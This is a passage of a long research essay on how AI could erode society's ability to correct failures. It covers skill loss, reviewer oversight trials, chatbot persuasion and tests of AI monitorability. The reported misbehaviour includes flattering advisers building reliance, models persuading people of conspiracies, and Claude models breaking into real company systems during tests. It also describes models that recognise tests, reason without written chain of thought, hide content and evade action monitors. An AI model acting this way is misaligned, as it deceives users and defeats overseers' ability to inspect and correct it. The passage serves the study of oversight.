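He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that comes from expecting a technological leap and may happen before the leap does. If the public believed superhuman AI was near, it might force a halt to development, which would make that belief false.

As evidence, Jedlička points to the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the recent strikes in creative industries over the use of AI. He notes that the workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

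The best reply is that such resistance has worked through leverage that AI would remove. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in 2023 because studios still needed them to write. The Luddites, whose employers could increasingly do without them, didn't stop mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by arguing that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt.

But this reply works only once people have lost their leverage. If they resist while employers, tax authorities and armies still depend on them, they could preserve the ability to correct failures. Jedlička therefore has a good case against a smooth, unopposed decline, but a weaker one against permanent loss. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. A violent conflict over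 AI could also be a severe failure itself and destroy some of the institutions needed for recovery.

His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. If one society loses the capacity to correct its failures, others that adopted AI more slowly may still have it and be able to help. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that competition pushes nearly every country to lose that capacity too.

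### Facial recognition and protest in China

The argument about seizing power assumes that a government can use AI to control its opponents with less help from people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar claim in China. It compared records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. The records came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Of the nearly 3 million contracts, 28,023 were purchases by police and other public security bodies from facial-recognition firms. The paper also tracked the new software that the industry's 7,837 firms registered.

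Local police bought only slightly more facial recognition technology just before an episode of unrest, but much more in the following quarter. Police forces that had bought more of it later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs that involve using it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause unrest. The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They estimated how strongly conditions favoured unrest in each of 344 prefectures from 18 weather measurements, such as rain, fog and temperature. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police had bought more facial recognition technology by the previous quarter.

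It did, whereas AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible rather than some general feature of places that buy AI. Earlier unrest doesn't explain the result either, because places with more of it didn't react differently to the weather.

The purchases also strengthened the industry. Two years after its first contract with police in an area with above-average unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. Such contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the technology, and better technology makes unrest easier to suppress.

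The economists don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, and they infer the police's motives from the timing of contracts. GDELT relies on published news, which the state can censor, but they note that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest and that other sources give similar counts. The data end in 2020, so they cover facial-recognition cameras but not AI systems that can plan, write and act.

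The study supports the premise that AI can help an existing government contain opposition while hiring fewer police. It is much weaker evidence about seizures of power, because the desk staff who run the cameras could still refuse. It also didn't measure whether officials corrected fewer mistakes, though there is some reason to think they might. Some researchers argue that reports of local protests help China's central government learn about problems that local officials would rather hide. If so, a technology that prevents protests also removes one way the government notices its own failures.

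### Models that people don't want to give up

A system can be hard to withdraw even if nobody uses force to protect it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for more than a year, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or confidant. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and the company soon did. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

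The protest delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI could have removed the model at any time, and gave way for commercial reasons. It had acted faster in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and began to reverse it three days later. Users had had little time to get used to that update, and many were complaining about it. A company that found a dangerous fault in a well-loved model would face pressure both to withdraw it and to keep it, and neither episode shows which pressure would be stronger.

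Businesses may depend on a model for more practical reasons. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that the chairs consider the models a security risk and believe removing them later would take years. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor.

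A company that has adapted a model to its own data and built products around it may well need a long time to replace it. The makers of an open-weight model also can't recall copies others have downloaded, so each user has to find and remove its own. But a company that runs its own copy can inspect it, keep a known version and carry on if the supplier disappears. The warning is a forecast from politicians who want to restrict the models, and isn't based on an observed attempt to remove one. In an emergency, a company might cut a faulty model off from customer data within hours, even if replacing the model takes years.

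### The enrichment paradox

Removal becomes harder if people forget how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of this process. It describes people's skill, H, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D, on scales from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half of the formula represents learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again even if they have no skill left. The second half represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more and is scaled by β.

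In a second equation, delegation grows when AI's capability, K, exceeds people's skill, and when other people are delegating. This creates a loop in which people delegate because AI is better, lose skill as a result, and then have more reason to delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of K. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and under 0.05 at 0.95. They therefore put a critical threshold at about 0.85, beyond which a small improvement in AI causes a large loss of human skill. They named the paradox after a similar effect in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

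Skill returns slowly because people who have lost it have little to build on. If everybody stops delegating, the equation implies that people with no skill take about 4.6/α units of time to get halfway back to full skill, more than four times the roughly 1.1/α needed by people who had kept a quarter of it. Recovery is therefore possible, but dependence becomes nearly permanent in the model because unskilled people keep delegating and so never practise.

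This is a model, not a measurement of any society. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rates using published studies of skill loss in students, doctors, navigators and pilots, but each group had only one measured decline, so almost any curve would fit. They also matched the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, which fell most where internet use was highest. Other factors could explain that pattern, and it isn't evidence for or against a sudden collapse. They describe the threshold as hypothetical and not yet observed.

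The threshold also depends on how the simulation was built. In the equations alone, a fully skilled society remains stable until K reaches 1. The lower threshold appears when random variation pushes some simulated people into dependence and they don't recover. By the team's measure, which compares AI with human experts on four professional tests, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, and later models scored at least 0.94. If these scores reflect performance in real work, a collapse should already be under way in professions that delegate heavily, and repeatedly testing the same workers without AI could detect it.

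Correction may depend more on how skill is distributed than on its average. In a hospital with an average skill of 0.16, 16 doctors in 100 could be fully skilled and the rest have no skill, or all 100 could be equally poor. Only in the first case could the hospital keep its emergency department open during an AI failure and use its experts to retrain the others. Park and colleagues found that making everyone do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and that raising it above 0.5 required two-fifths of tasks. An organisation that only needs to survive a failure might do better to keep a small team in constant practice than to have everyone practise occasionally.

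### Removals that went quickly

So far, several organisations have given up AI systems without much trouble. McDonald's tested automated ordering at more than 100 US drive-throughs for about three years, then announced in June 2024 that it would switch the system off by the end of July. Staff went back to taking the orders. In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 customer service job cuts after introducing an AI voice system. Within weeks it reversed the decision and admitted it had been wrong to think the roles were unnecessary.

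In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March and restored it four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of software developers in Italy with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. But Italians also made more use of tools to bypass the block, so some of the recovery may have come from people still using ChatGPT.

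The Italian case shows that a regulator can get a popular AI system withdrawn and corrected within a month. But ChatGPT was four months old when the block began, and most Italian developers had learned to program without it. McDonald's still had employees who could take an order, and the Commonwealth Bank changed its mind while it could still get its experienced staff back. A bank that changed its mind ten years after closing its call centres would have to recruit and train people before it could switch off its AI.

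## Experiments on people who supervise AI or are persuaded by it

An organisation that keeps its experienced staff can still fail to correct an AI system if those staff don't notice it going wrong. Regulators rely heavily on people to notice such failures. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Researchers have begun to test how well such reviewers perform and how easily an AI system can change their minds.

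### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 participants an AI system that became steadily less accurate. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had set it to be right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

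Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with the AI 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

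The trial also tested *cognitive forcing*, a technique meant to keep reviewers thinking for themselves. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds, while the other half saw the AI's answer first. Answering first gave no overall benefit, and in the last block those who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% in the other group. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. They could have done better by ignoring the AI, but they often gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed.

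Participants' confidence in their initial answers had fallen by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, the faulty system weakened the judgement people needed to recognise the fault, which is a form of coupling.

The damage was probably easy to reverse, since participants could still classify the sounds well without help. The failure was in noticing the AI's decline, and a hospital that found the fault some other way could have switched the system off. A doctor on a ward would also have the patient's other symptoms to go on, though less time and more distractions. More importantly for the disabling share, the trial didn't compare the AI with a failing older instrument, such as a faulty blood-pressure monitor.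 It shows that people can miss an AI's decline, but not that they miss it more often than other technical faults.

### Better results with AI, weaker skills without it

Reviewers can also make a good system worse. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants scored 81% with help from an AI that was right 90% of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors often reject correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI.

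In some tasks, AI helps people catch what they would otherwise miss. According to Knowable Magazine, an analysis of 43 clinical trials concluded that doctors find more polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, when AI assists them during a colonoscopy. AI can also help people check other AI systems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise computer code that ChatGPT had written. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

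But doctors who get used to such help may do worse without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

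The study was observational, and other changes could explain part of the drop. The two periods had different patients, and the centres were busier in the second, which may have left doctors more tired. The researchers also did not test whether the doctors' skills returned after a period without AI. The study is still some of the best evidence of skill loss, because it measured experts doing their ordinary work.

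The two colonoscopy findings are compatible. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients before AI arrives, in 34% with its help, and in 22% when it is unavailable. The detection rate rises six points while the AI works and falls six points while it doesn't, so the hospital's average rate improves if the AI works more than half the time. But the losses all occur when the AI has failed, which is when the hospital needs its doctors' own skill to correct the problem.

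### Supervisors who get worse at supervising

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on the *irony of automation*, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

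According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this problem worse. An agent can produce plans, tool commands and results faster than anyone can read them. The person approving each step is usually the user, who wants the job finished. After many requests for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

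Training could then reinforce these habits. Developers often use people's approval as evidence that a system did well, and a tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on that approval produces more such summaries, and supervisors look even less closely. An agent might also learn which of its failures people rarely check. This coupling would be especially damaging because poor supervision of one system would make the next harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

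They propose six kinds of remedy:

- *Strategic friction* makes a reviewer think before approving, for example by recording a decision before seeing the agent's.
- *Decision design* saves people's attention for actions that need human judgement, and leaves routine checks to software.
- *Behavioural monitoring* tests the reviewers, for example by planting known errors to see whether they catch them.
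- *Training and exercises* include regular work without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling* measures include breaks and moving people between tasks.
- *Role design* ensures that whoever approves an output has the expertise to judge it and does not profit from approving it.

In the heart-sound trial, one form of strategic friction, having people decide before they see the AI's answer, didn't help. Earlier experiments had been more encouraging, so the value of deciding first may depend on the task. Planted errors look more promising because they show when a reviewer's attention has slipped, even if the reviewer hasn't noticed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Doing so would give reviewers a reason to look for the planted errors and neglect the real ones.

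One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to judge a document, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while a longer plan is already under way. But much of their evidence that agents specifically wear people down comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI. This evidence supports their concern about attention better than it supports a forecast of how years of supervision will affect people.

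Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, as some expect, because explanations can be wrong and people who are already tired have to read them. Others expect AI to become reliable enough not to need close supervision, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that developers can achieve this by training on users' ratings, since users often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that discourage them from checking.

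### Political persuasion by chatbots

An AI system might talk a supervisor out of acting on a problem they have noticed. The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics, but they show how much a short conversation can change people's views.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to test how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved about 12 points towards the position it argued for. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI.

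Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to people's values. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an older version of GPT-4o. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add only 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one. Groups much smaller than the leading AI companies can therefore build persuasive models.

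The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The number of claims mattered most for persuasion, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Lying itself didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling one to invent information had no significant effect.

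Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind. They drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. AI also persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

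Participants judged poorly whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought the other side had lied. A supervisor who relies on an AI system's own explanation of an incident could have the same difficulty. The results also suggest a simple precaution, limiting how much the system can write when it asks for approval, though nobody in these experiments was supervising an AI.

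The effects faded with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the later experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading makes a single conversation long before an election less worrying, but it helps less in an emergency, because an engineer whom the system talks out of a shutdown may see the mistake only after the damage is done.

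### The same ability can correct false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used the same ability to correct people's errors. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their specific evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

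*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found that they had not consistently applied their rules for screening participants, as Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, they reported the problem to the journal themselves and said their findings held in a reanalysis. In September 2026 they released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the reduction in conspiracy belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

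Later experiments found similar effects. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to beliefs rooted in long-standing prejudice. ScienceUpFirst describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or to an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on the study of antisemitic theories, so replications by unrelated teams would be especially useful.

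In the most informative test, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of their experiments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
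|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was not told to be accurate, truth had no advantage on average. Whether it argued for or against the theory, the AI relied on supplying many relevant claims faster than a listener could check them. Participants rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. Telling the AI to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theory by about two-thirds, while arguing against it worked nearly as well as before.

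The instruction didn't remove the effect completely, because a model can mislead people with true statements. For instance, it can mention a real secret programme without explaining why the programme is unrelated to the theory. Checking each claim separately would reveal few errors.

Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case against the theory also had much more influence on what people said they would post online. When the AI then admitted to misleading people and corrected its false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had heard which falsehoods, and corrected them immediately. A company or government that was misleading the public would have no reason to reveal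 this information, so others would have to discover the falsehoods before they could correct them.

Which effect prevails therefore depends heavily on who runs the model and what they allow it to do. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues let four newer models invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all increased belief in it, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. People who consult models like GPT-5.2 might more easily recognise a failure that officials deny. If the officials control the model, however, they can remove that protection, and persuasion then adds to the problem of entrenched power.

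### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people chose to have on Claude.ai during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude to classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

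They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that the conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For example, an AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

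Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. This is mildly reassuring about technical supervision, but a programmer can accept a bad answer without showing any of the signs the researchers looked for.

They found evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some people sent their partner a message the AI had written and quickly regretted it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to mention it.

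Anyone who relied on users' ratings to find failures would miss those that users hadn't noticed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. But ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. The training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe has the same weakness.

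Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who left ratings had changed. Because they analysed each conversation separately, they also couldn't tell whether individual users were becoming more reliant.

### How an adviser gains influence

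In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) mathematically models that process for an AI system that can only give advice. People are free to ignore such a system, which may make it seem safe, but they may become less likely to ignore it over time. In Oberman's example, a driver checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone.

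The model calls the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice ε. After each round of advice it becomes

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A message can build reliance by flattering the user, even if its advice is harmless. Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.02, and the user starts out fully independent. After ten rounds, the user follows the advice 60% of the time. If the adviser then stops encouraging reliance, it takes another 34 rounds for that share to fall to 30%.

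Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still achieve if the adviser worked against them. Someone who relies on the adviser in 60% of rounds can carry out their own plan in only the other 40%. By this standard, people lose power even to an adviser that never misleads them. Sharma and colleagues, however, would not consider a sailor disempowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars if the sailor has satellite navigation. Their standard suits everyday life, when the system works, but Oberman's is more relevant to correction, which people need when the advice is wrong.

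An adviser that seeks approval has a reason to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. For example, an adviser that flatters a user might lose 2.9 units of approval now, because the answer is less useful, but gain 0.2 extra units in every later round. The gains total 2.8 units over 15 rounds, which is less than the loss, and 3.0 over 16 rounds, which is more. In an example of his own, Oberman proves that the adviser's best strategy changes at the same point, with no attempt to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds and some in sessions of 16. A tester who ran only short sessions would conclude that the system was safe.

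Oberman finds that resetting the relationship often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, and that a fixed limit on the adviser's influence protects part of what the person can still achieve. Neither measure recovers what the person has already lost. The model leaves out loss of skill and people who learn from advice and use it to make better plans of their own. It shows how reliance could grow unnoticed, but researchers would have to follow the same users for months to find out whether this happens.

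### From individuals to institutions

A hospital can learn of a failure that most of its doctors miss. In the heart-sound trial, one participant in eight mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. If 20 doctors each independently had that chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be 1 − 0.875²⁰, or 93%. The true figure would be lower, because doctors with similar training tend to miss similar things. The doctor who noticed would also have to speak up, and a manager would have to take the complaint seriously even though the other 19 doctors had not complained.

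A hospital could also test the AI itself instead of relying on its doctors' alertness. For example, it could give the AI ten recordings with known diagnoses every week and investigate if the AI gets three or more wrong. If accuracy has dropped from 96% to 60%, this test has an 83% chance of detecting the drop in the first week. If accuracy is still 96%, the chance of a false alarm is below 1%. Schlicker and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals and developers, who can see patterns across many patients, monitor AI systems themselves.

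Institutions can also make supervision worse than it looks in a laboratory. Duke Health's *Comment* says clinicians need four things to review AI output effectively: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. An experimenter can provide all four for an afternoon, but a hospital under financial pressure may cut the time first, and a doctor who often overrules the AI may have to explain the delays. Over several years, the hospital may also train junior doctors who have never worked without AI. Neither a test of 40 recordings nor a three-month comparison could detect that loss of experience.

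In the persuasion experiments, each participant heard one side of an argument, usually from a single stranger. Voters and officials also hear from opponents, colleagues and journalists, who can expose a false claim that the listener missed. But if all these people consult the same faulty model before they meet, they may all make the same mistake, and an experiment that tests people one at a time would not reveal this.

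## Tests of whether AI systems can still be inspected

A hospital can test a diagnostic AI on recordings whose diagnoses it already knows. An AI agent that writes software or manages a computer network does too many different things for such a test to cover, so developers also inspect how it works. Before release, they *audit* the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted goals. During use, they *monitor* it to notice failures and stop harmful actions. If something goes wrong anyway, they *investigate* to trace the cause.

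*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the evidence available to inspectors. An action log records the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Most current models also work through a problem in ordinary language before answering or acting, and this written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*. The evidence also includes a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. When several AI systems work together, inspectors can also read the messages they send one another.

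Suppose an agent deletes a security check while trying to speed up a payment system. The log records the deletion. The agent's written reasoning may show whether it thought the check was a duplicate or knew what it was for. If the agent wrote nothing about the check, its activations might still contain the answer, but someone would have to decode them.

Audits work only if a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Monitoring works only if a harmful action looks different from a harmless one, or if the model's reasoning reveals the harm. Developers now commonly have one AI agent monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Investigators depend on complete and unaltered records.

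Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an investigation can recover incidents from stored records but can also miss some. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

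Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken one person more than 75 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, although Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, but the records survived, so Anthropic could still trace it and notify those affected.

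### Why AISI expects inspection to get harder

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how long such methods will keep working. The AISI team interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed published research. They concluded that current methods depend on features of today's models that are likely to erode, and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace them. They identified more than 20 ways this could happen, and the table lists the main ones.

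| Evidence | Why it works today | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models write out their thinking on hard problems in readable text | Models solve harder problems without writing, or new designs reason entirely in activations |
| Action logs | Many harmful actions are obviously harmful | Tasks become too complex for a reviewer to judge |
| Audits | Models often behave in tests as they do elsewhere | Models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
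| Stored memory | Agents keep notes and exchange messages in text | Agents store memories as numbers, or keep learning after the audit |
| Activations | Researchers can link some patterns to concepts that people understand | Models develop concepts that people don't share |

The team rated the likelihood of many of these changes. "Likely" meant a 55–75% chance that a problem would reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and the experts disagreed about important points. Some doubted that reasoning in activations would replace written reasoning. The experts also disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm, and whether a model's misbehaviour in a staged test is much evidence of how it would behave in real use.

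The number of possible problems is also stronger evidence that some method will weaken than that all of them will. If 20 independent problems each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88%, but most of the other methods would probably still work. The greater danger is a common cause that weakens several methods at once, such as a rise in general ability that lets models do more without writing out their reasoning and also recognise tests. UK AISI warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the relevant properties.

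AISI said existing techniques "largely work well" for today's systems. Taylor, writing personally on the forum LessWrong, added that inspectors can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad and find a hidden goal that the model is aware of having. Unwanted behaviour that the model can't describe is usually much harder to find.

Because one cause could disable several inspection methods at once, developers should use methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They should leave at least one informative source, such as written reasoning, out of training so that it remains an independent check. They should also keep logs detailed enough for investigators to reproduce what a model did.

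### What weakened between May and December

Researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning was useful for monitoring AI systems but might not stay so. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable", that reading their reasoning worked better than watching their actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

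*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports the results of tests on models that developers had not yet released. Many of the properties the researchers tracked were weakening, some faster than they had expected in May. The Chinese news site Ifeng Tech described the tests in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only 6-minute problems. Anyone monitoring Astra's written reasoning on a 40-minute problem might therefore see only the answer.

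Independent researchers got a similar result with a wider set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

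Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, like Astra, was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). But a model that can reason without writing doesn't necessarily do so, and many harmful projects would need far more than 40 minutes of thought.

AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the test does not measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

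In a simulated environment, monitoring only the models' actions also caught a smaller share of forbidden actions by recent models than by earlier ones, though it still caught nearly all those that required the most complicated steps. The researchers had switched off the models' usual safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in most runs, so the result doesn't show how often such actions would succeed in practice.

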